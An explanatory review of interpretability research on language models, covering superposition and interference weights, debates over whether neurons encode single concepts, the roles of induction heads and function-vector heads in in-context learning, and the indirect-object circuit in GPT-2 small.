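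The toy model also represents a feature by adding its direction, with a length proportional to the feature's strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that language models can process directions much less regularly. One steering vector produced a different behaviour at each of four lengths, and adding two vectors that steered for different tasks produced a vector that steered for an unrelated third task. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the results show what a model can do with a direction, not how it normally stores a concept. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a direction has the same meaning at every length.

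The toy network only stores and retrieves its input. Its compressed layer has no activation function, so it is a better model of a transformer's residual stream than of an MLP. The case for superposition in the residual stream is fairly direct, because GPT-2 small can distinguish about 50,000 tokens with only 768 dimensions.

Researchers also applied the idea to neurons. If a network computes more features than it has neurons, each neuron might have to represent several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues trained a smaller variant with neurons to compute absolute values, and it also learned to share neurons among features. But it was evidence from real networks that convinced many people. Anthropic (2023) pointed to a neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people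 to understand.

### Interference weights

If features overlap, the connections between them do too. In the pentagon, multiplying the compression matrix by its own transpose gives the effective weight from each input feature to each output. The network is only supposed to copy its input, so the weight from feature 1 to output 3 should be zero. Instead it is −1.171, nearly as large in magnitude as the 1.447 weight from each feature to its own output. Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They are a side effect of the compression and either have no effect on the network's performance or make it worse.

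Someone who reads a circuit from the weights will see interference weights alongside the useful ones. To tell them apart, the team removed one weight at a time and checked whether the loss rose. They also trained two networks from different random seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

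In this first model the useful weights were also larger, so a size threshold would have removed most of the interference. Useful and interfering weights had seemed harder to separate in real networks, so the team built a second toy model, which had to approximate a more complicated set of connections between 128 features using 16 dimensions. In this model the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size. However, the team had to search for settings that produced this overlap, and could not get it to persist in fully trained networks. The second model shows that interference can be hard to identify by size, but provides little evidence of how often this happens. Olah and colleagues asked readers to treat all of this work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

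A year later, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model had 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input, and listed the weights of all direct connections between tokens, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

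For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affected the prediction, it made the prediction worse. Tokens have known meanings, so a badly chosen set of features can't explain this case.

The team scored each weight by how much it changed the model's output, which they called its effectiveness. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, while those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

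This is good evidence that a trained transformer's running total contains the kind of interference that the toy model predicts. The model was still improving when the team stopped training it, so more training might have removed some of the harmful weights. However, nearly half of a random sample of weights helped at least slightly on average, and keeping only those with a statistically clear benefit would still leave tens of millions to interpret in a very small model. Turner and colleagues suspect that better scoring of the weights won't fix this, and that researchers need a better set of features first. Other teams avoid the problem by training networks whose weights are mostly zero.

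### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence about neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found one of the best-known pieces of that evidence in 2019, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. For the paper, Cammarata studied Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

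Better tools account for part of the difference. One neuron in the new audit responded to text about the Titanic and also seemed to have some unrelated functions. It often detected that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it analysed only earlier words. Other cases fit a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron with one function acquires related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

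The 90% figure is rough and comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits. It depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one job. "Do it yourself" looks unrelated to "iy" until someone knows how the neuron developed, but an inventive auditor could probably connect most pairs of concepts. A fair test would include invented neurons, made by combining the activations of two unrelated ones, and check how often auditors noticed them.

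The image experiments are harder to dismiss. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of space forced unrelated concepts together, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, a form of merging that the toy model rules out because its features are independent.

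According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, MIT Technology Review reported that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the best models at less than 0.01%. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because a label for every neuron would not explain how thousands of them produce an answer together.

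A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), added more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many smaller "experts" and routes each token to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but this test was easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, the team switched neurons off and replaced their activations with values predicted from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They concluded that most neurons have one dominant role, while some really are polysemantic.

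The sparsity result came from a single model, and the way the router sorts tokens may have inflated it. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) examined how selective the experts' neurons are, meaning how few distinct tokens set off their strongest activations. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm had sorted the same tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends less on the token itself.

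They also measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This is consistent with the claim that each neuron has one job, but it means that someone explaining a single prediction in a larger model has more neurons to read. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that neurons were no worse than SAEs in this respect.

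### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, point out that most earlier work had judged neurons by the inputs that make them fire. They looked instead at what a neuron contributes when it fires. An MLP neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the running total, so it always pushes the total along the same line, whatever input activated it.

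The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates that push into words by estimating how a small change to the activations at some layer would affect the model's output, averaged over many positions in text. By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how the two views differ. It fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but its effect on the output is to promote the word "John". An existing automated description of when it fires did not mention John.

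The output view is also biased, because it can count two ideas as one if they share a word. Someone who wants to detect hacking would still find this neuron awkward to use. The 1% is a share of cases, so it can't be compared with Cammarata's 90%, which is a share of neuron poles. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add a lot of noise to the lens's average, and built an improved version that mostly discards them.

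Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They also switched neurons off to see how the model stores facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts. In their second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

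### Which version of superposition survives

These results are evidence against the claim that neurons in language models are mostly arbitrary mixtures of unrelated concepts, but if anything they strengthen the case for superposition in the running total. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), and each adds its output to a running total with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so if most neurons have a distinct meaning and keep it across layers, their outputs have to overlap.

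Linsefors (2026) makes the same division in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the running total, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. On this view, the toy model describes the running total correctly, because the two are similar, but extending it to neurons was a mistake.

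Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was never the right explanation for Inception v1. The experiments on architecture and size support this claim for image networks. The question is less settled for language models because nobody has yet independently checked the 90% figure. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai was still planning a study to check it.

### A toy model with a confounder of its own

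A toy model that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025 seemed to show that a network can compute more functions than it has neurons, whether or not networks usually do. The model had 50 neurons and was trained to compute 100 functions, $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input $x_i$. The trained network had a lower loss than one that computes a single function with each neuron and ignores the other 50, so it appeared to be computing more than 50 functions. Researchers called this compressed computation.

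Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues found another explanation, which they set out in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). The network did not pass its inputs straight to the output. It first gave each of the 100 inputs a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and later read the answers back along the same directions. Random directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so each answer picked up small amounts of the other inputs. To match its training labels, the MLP therefore had to do two jobs at once. Its effective target was

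$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$

where the matrix $M$ holds the corrections for these overlaps. The team describes $Mx$ as noise in the labels, because it has nothing to do with the functions the network was supposed to learn. But $M$ stays the same throughout training, and a network can learn to predict part of it. Although each overlap is small, every input overlaps with 99 others, and the squares of those overlaps add up to about 0.1.

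The low loss could therefore have come from a clever way of sharing neurons or from fitting the mixing term. In the original design, the two always occurred together. Bhagat and colleagues separated them by removing the random directions and adding $Mx$ directly to the labels, so they could vary the mixing while keeping the 100 functions and 50 neurons fixed. If the network had found a way to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, it should have kept its advantage on clean labels. But the advantage shrank as they reduced the mixing, and they concluded that it depended entirely on the noise.

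Two further results supported the same conclusion. The directions the trained network used lay mainly in a subspace determined by $M$. The team also built a solution from $M$ by hand, without training. It beat the earlier baselines, and its errors followed a pattern similar to the trained network's. It did not reproduce all of the network's properties, which is one reason the title includes "probably".

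The result concerns one toy model, and other networks may still compute more functions than they have neurons. Braun and colleagues chose every function and generated every input, but the confounder came from the random directions, a part of the design that seemed irrelevant to the question.

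## Induction heads and in-context learning

Bhagat and colleagues could remove the confounder from their toy model by leaving out the random directions. It is less obvious what to leave out of a language model, where many mechanisms form during one training run. Induction heads are a well-studied case. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt, without any change to its parameters.

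Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. For few-shot accuracy, they put several worked examples of a task in the prompt, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and check whether the model continues with "Cairo". The token-loss difference needs no task. It compares how well a model predicts tokens early and late in long texts:

$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on the $t$-th token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$.

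Olsson and colleagues chose the token-loss difference because it does not depend on a particular set of tasks. They noted that it correlates on average with few-shot performance, but later work has shown that the two measures can diverge.

### The two-step circuit

Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, a rule that researchers write as [A][B] ... [A] → [B]. Olsson and colleagues used the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the model reads "Dursleys" as "D", "urs" and "leys". To predict "leys" after a later "urs", the model uses two attention heads:

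1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies into each position a record of the token before it. The position of the first "leys" now holds the information that "urs" preceded it.
2. When the model reaches the next "urs", the induction head in a later layer looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It attends to the first "leys" and raises the score of "leys" as the next token.

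An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this. A head compares the current position with the information at each earlier position, and without the first step, the position of "leys" has no information about the token before it.

The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in training. Researchers therefore identify induction heads by running the model on a random sequence followed by a copy of it. A head qualifies if, in the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the current token in the first copy and raises that token's score.

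This account of the circuit holds up well in small networks. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described replacing the heads' attention in two-layer networks with idealised patterns. Making the first head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing that head. Giving the induction head a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and extending the rule to match pairs of tokens recovered another 10%.

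### Six arguments from 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points in training. The smallest had one layer and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They gave six arguments for their hypothesis:

1. Timing: induction heads form at the same stage of training at which the token-loss difference jumps.
2. Architecture: a change that makes induction heads easier to form also makes the jump come earlier.
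3. Ablation: removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces the token-loss difference.
4. Generality: some heads that copy random tokens also do more abstract work, such as attending to the matching word in a translation.
5. Mechanism: the weights of small models show how induction heads work and why they should help with prediction.
6. Continuity: small and large models look alike on the available measurements, so the simplest explanation is that they share a mechanism.

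The token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. During this window the models got better at completing later mentions of "the Dursleys" but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never showed this sudden rise.

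To go beyond timing, the team gave one-layer models a shortcut. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a list of numbers, called a key, at each earlier position. The team let each head blend every key with the one before it:

$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ converts it into a share between 0 and 1. A head could then detect what came before each token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models made the jump and two-layer models made it sooner. But the change would help any mechanism that needs to know the previous token, so the experiment does not distinguish induction from other such mechanisms.

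Ablation gave the strongest evidence, but the team had no ablations for their full-scale models, where removing every head in turn takes much more computation. They graded their evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
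| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues warned that the correlational evidence for large models "could be confounded". They suggested that a model at this stage of training might be learning to combine heads across layers in general. That would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time, and the other mechanisms might account for much of the in-context learning. The team also had only about 15 saved versions of each large model, so changes that happened at somewhat different times could look simultaneous.

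Another of their results raises doubts about the measure. After the jump, the token-loss difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in the model with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Large models are usually much better at few-shot learning, so a score that barely distinguishes these models is unlikely to be a good guide to it.

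### A second kind of head

By 2024, two other teams had found function vector (FV) heads, which seemed to do something different from induction heads. The output of an FV head encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Adding the average outputs of these heads gives a vector for a task such as naming capitals. If an experimenter inserts this vector while the model processes a prompt with no useful examples, the model often carries out the task.

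In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with FV heads in 12 open models of between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they showed the model the same sequence of 50 random tokens twice. The score is the average share of the head's attention that goes from a token's second occurrence to the token that followed its first occurrence.

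For the FV score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this helped:

$S_{\mathrm{FV}} = p(y \mid \tilde{x},\ a := \bar{a}) - p(y \mid \tilde{x})$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, $a$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}$ is its average on intact prompts. A head with a high score carries information about the task that the shuffled examples lack.

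The heads with the highest FV scores were mostly different from those with the highest induction scores. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top FV heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads, and the top induction heads had similarly high FV scores.

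How the heads develop during training suggests why. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became FV heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction may help a head learn the more effective FV mechanism, after which the head stops doing induction. This does not explain the FV heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, they suggest that FV heads may combine induction with something else. The ablations are evidence against this, because removing FV heads that have little induction behaviour still does a lot of damage.

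### Ablation with exclusion

Because the scores are correlated, an experimenter who runs an ordinary ablation can credit the wrong heads. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% of FV heads are about 20 heads. If they follow the typical pattern, they rank roughly 50th to 100th for induction. Removing the top 10% of induction heads, about 100 of them, will then also remove many of the top FV heads, and the experimenter may attribute their effect to induction.

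Yin and Steinhardt therefore used "ablation with exclusion". When they removed heads in order of induction score, they skipped any in the top 2% by FV score. When they removed heads in order of FV score, they skipped any in the top 2% by induction score. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the FV heads.

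Before they added the exclusion rule, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. With the rule, the result depended on the size of the model and on the measure:

| Measure | Model size | Removing induction heads but keeping the top FV heads | Removing FV heads but keeping the top induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | Above 1 billion parameters | About the same effect as removing random heads | Large drop |
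| Token-loss difference | Below 160 million | About the same effect as removing random heads | About the same effect as removing random heads |
| Token-loss difference | Above 345 million | Larger drop | Smaller drop |

In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and FV heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. As models grew, the gap in favour of FV heads widened, while the induction heads' lead on the token-loss difference narrowed. Earlier researchers had mostly studied induction heads in small models, where they would not have learned from few-shot accuracy that another kind of head mattered more.

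Both experiments exclude heads that score high on both measures from ablation, so they can't show how much these heads contribute or by which mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that these heads explain most of the earlier damage from removing induction heads. Their results fit this explanation, but the heads could still be helping through induction. As in any ablation, redundant heads could also hide a real effect of removing induction heads.

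The division into two kinds of head is probably also incomplete. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined prompts in which every sum is one too high. It describes a group of heads that work much like induction heads but pass on the function "add one" instead of copying a token. The same kind of head appeared in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the group did not overlap with the FV heads.

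### Training a model with less reason to copy

Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a trained model shows only whether the model depends on that head then. Few-shot learning could have needed induction heads to develop even if the model can do without them by the end of training, as the stepping-stone conjecture suggests. Testing this possibility requires changing the training.

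Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, made such a change and named their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but its training loss leaves out every token that an induction head could have predicted. These are the positions

$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j)\ \text{for some}\ i < j \,\}$

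where $x_j$ is the token at position $j$. In other words, a token does not count if it and the token before it have already appeared as a pair. The second "leys" after "urs" is left out, so training does not reward the model for predicting it. A token that comes up again after a different token still counts, because copying could not have predicted it.

The team trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX. The rule left out 31.7% of the tokens, which introduced a confounder of its own, since a model might copy badly just because it had learned from fewer tokens. They therefore trained a third model that left out the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, they compared all three:

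| Training | Accuracy at repeating random tokens | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens left out | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Losing almost a third of the training signal made hardly any difference to copying. The choice of tokens did.

HAPAX also reduced the number of heads with an induction score above 80%, from 12 of 128 in the ordinary model to one. The 12 heads reached that score suddenly, while the one HAPAX head's score rose gradually. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest induction scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

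Şahin and colleagues had first tried to suppress induction heads directly by penalising their defining attention pattern. The model kept copying but read the information from a neighbouring position. A low induction score therefore does not prove that a model has stopped copying, which is why the test on random tokens matters.

### Few-shot learning without much copying

The team then tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks where the model has to produce an answer instead of picking it out of the question, such as naming capitals, forming plurals or translating words. Copying can still help in some of these tasks. Matching musicians to their instruments has only four possible answers, so the right one often appears among the five examples in the prompt. The ordinary model scored 23.9% on this task, about what it would get by guessing among the four answers. When the team chose only examples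 whose answers differed from the correct one, the model scored 0%.

They therefore ran every task both ways:

| Prompts | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Tasks with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer may appear in the examples | 20.6% | 19.5% | 13 favour HAPAX, 9 favour ordinary training |
| Right answer never appears in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 26 favour HAPAX, 2 favour ordinary training |

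HAPAX's seven-point lead in the second row does not show that the training made the model better at learning tasks. It seems to discourage repetition, since the model got worse at repeating natural text as training went on. Avoiding repetition helps when the right answer is never among the examples, even if the model has not understood the task.

The better evidence comes from tasks in which excluding the answer made little difference. On capitals, the HAPAX model scored 42.3% both ways, while the ordinary model scored 29.6% and 30.7%. A reluctance to repeat may have helped here too, but it could not have told the model which capital was right. Both models scored low on many other tasks, so those tasks are weak evidence of what a more capable model would do. On translation, for example, the ordinary model got only 4.3% right and the HAPAX model 6.1%.

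The timing also weakens the link between induction and few-shot learning. In two more pairs of models, the ordinary models' token-loss difference peaked around step 1,600. Few-shot accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose in the ordinary and HAPAX models together.

Şahin and colleagues also examined what the token-loss difference measures. In the ordinary model it jumped as usual, while in the HAPAX model it got worse over training. They then recalculated the difference using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The ordinary model's jump disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly.

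### How far the HAPAX result reaches

The main comparison uses one random seed per method. The two further pairs used different seeds, but also different hardware and numerical precision, and showed the same general pattern. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed it too. HAPAX scored 25.2% on the standard prompts, compared with 23.0% for the other model, and 30.3% compared with 18.4% when the answer was excluded. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a much larger model. The random-masking control ran for only 5,000 of the 19,900 steps, which covers the period when copying normally emerges but is too short to compare final few-shot accuracy.

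HAPAX weakened induction without eliminating it. At the end of training, accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than in the ordinary model, and one strong induction head remained. FV heads still developed, and removing them reduced few-shot accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that FV heads need the usual sudden rise of induction heads, but a weaker form of induction might be enough to help them develop.

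A stricter version of HAPAX also left out near matches, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It reduced copying by 89%, but few-shot accuracy fell to 10.9% on the standard prompts and 12.8% with the answer excluded, both below the ordinary model's. Induction may therefore contribute something to these tasks. But this version left out 52.5% of all tokens, and without a random control of the same size, it is unclear whether accuracy fell because of less copying or less training signal.

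### Which parts of the 2022 claim hold

Induction heads do cause much of the improvement in predicting later tokens. Olsson and colleagues showed this by ablation only in small models, but later experiments added causal evidence from larger ones. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated ablation with exclusion on three new models built around a 3-billion-parameter design. In all three, removing induction heads damaged the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did, while removing FV heads did more damage to few-shot performance.

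Even among models of similar size, how much a model relied on induction heads varied with how the team had built it. One model started with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and another ran some of its layers twice. These two models relied on induction heads more than the standard model did, on both measures. In the model that grew, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

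The evidence from timing and ordinary ablations that linked induction heads to few-shot learning was confounded. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short copied sequences into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. At the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve.

Yet when Sabry and Belz removed the top induction heads from their ordinary billion-parameter model, its few-shot score fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when they removed random heads. This suggests that induction drives few-shot learning, but they did not exclude FV heads, so some of the drop may come from heads that score highly on both the induction and FV measures.

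Previous-token heads may be part of the shared cause that Olsson and colleagues suspected. Şahin and colleagues found that removing the two strongest previous-token heads from their ordinary model brought its accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model was less sensitive. A model that learns to record the previous token can use that record for induction and perhaps for other mechanisms, which could then develop alongside it. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the timing in large models.

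Whether induction heads account for "most" in-context learning depends on how in-context learning is defined. If it means the difference in loss between early and late tokens, the claim is well supported in small attention-only models and plausible at a billion parameters, where the jump disappeared once training stopped rewarding copying. If it means few-shot accuracy on tasks like those of Yin and Steinhardt, the claim fails for models above a billion parameters, because function vector (FV) heads matter more.

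Few-shot tasks also differ in how much they depend on copying, which remains important if the answer is in the prompt. When asked to pick the first of three listed words, Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar dependence for artificial token sequences. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely impaired one with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

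## Choosing narrow tasks inside a language model

Şahin and colleagues had to train new models to weaken the link between copying and few-shot learning. Most teams can't afford that, and they often want to understand an existing model, so they narrow the task instead. A model trained on text as varied as recipes and source code runs many mechanisms at once. But on a few hundred nearly identical sentences, most of those mechanisms do much the same thing each time, so they can't explain why the output differs between sentences.

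### What makes a task tractable

Researchers usually look for a task with these properties:

- A clear right answer, so that nobody has to judge whether the model succeeded.
- An answer of one token. A model feeds each token it produces back into the next prediction, so a longer answer would spread the behaviour over several runs.
- Sentences that are easy to turn into minimal pairs.
- Reliable performance. If the model is guessing, there may be no mechanism to find.
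- A graded measure of success. Accuracy changes only when the model's top choice changes, so it can miss a component that makes a small contribution.

The usual graded measure is the logit difference. Logits are the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities, and

$\text{logit}(\text{right}) - \text{logit}(\text{wrong}) = \ln \dfrac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{wrong})}$

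If both answers are names, a component that makes all names more likely raises both logits equally and doesn't change the difference between them, which removes one confounder. For the same reason, the measure can't detect the parts of the model that determine that a name should come next.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, because John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. A simple solution is to list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and give the one that is left.

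The team, mostly at Redwood Research, built the prompts from 15 templates, 100 first names and a short list of common places and objects. Every name, place and object was a single token, so positions lined up across prompts. They used each template with the names in both orders, because if Mary had always come before John, a head that copied the first name would always have been right.

Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, meaning that it typically gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts. Its average probability was only 49%, because the prompts can also continue with words like "the" or "his".

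How well a model should perform on the chosen task depends on the research question. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task because its answers are easy to score, its templates are easy to control, and GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong. GPT-2 small's accuracy in that study was 79.7%. This does not contradict the 99.3%, because a model can assign Mary a higher probability than John and still rank some other word first.

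### What the contrast prompts hold constant

For comparison, Wang and colleagues put three different names into the same templates, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name appears twice, so the rule no longer determines an answer.

They also used these prompts to remove heads from the model, replacing a head's output with its average over contrast prompts from the same template. This preserved whatever the head contributes to the grammar. An average over the original prompts would also have preserved the information that a name was repeated, because all of those prompts repeat a name.

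Ordinary activation patching measures everything that follows from changing a head, including its effects through later heads. To isolate one connection, the team introduced path patching:

1. Run the model on an original prompt and on its contrast prompt, and store the activations.
2. Run the original again with one head's output taken from the contrast prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record what a chosen receiver, such as a later head, would now get as input.
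3. Run the original once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and measure the change in the logit difference.

They began with the model's final scores as the receiver, found the heads that affected them directly, and then made those heads the receivers. Working backwards in this way, they arrived at 26 of the model's 144 heads:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and raise its score |
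| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Supply much the same signal by another route |
| Previous token | 2 | Record "John" at the next position, for the induction heads |
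| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone, then replace them |

The team checked the proposed roles separately. If a name mover copies names, giving it any name as input should raise that name's score. For each of the three name movers, the input name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to locate the repeated name, rather than to predict what followed it, which is the role that gave induction heads their name. Two of the induction heads passed the usual test on repeated random tokens, so a researcher who labelled them from that test alone would have misdescribed what they do in this task.

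### Separating a name from its position

The S-inhibition heads could reduce attention to "John" by carrying either the name itself or the position where it first appeared. In an ordinary prompt, the name and the position always identify the same word.

Wang and colleagues separated them with altered prompts. Swapping the first two names, for example, changes where John first appears but not who gives the drink. They took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each kind of altered prompt, inserted them into a run on the original, and measured the logit difference:

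| Information about the name | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. The six results fit

$2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$

with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. Here $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and $n$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted name. With both inverted, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

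The heads seem to encode relative position. Lengthening the text before the sentence, while keeping the same distance between the two occurrences of "John", left the logit difference essentially unchanged. The team did not work out exactly how the heads encode this.

### Testing the circuit

To test the whole account, the team kept the 26 heads at the positions where they matter and replaced every other head's output with its average. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's score.

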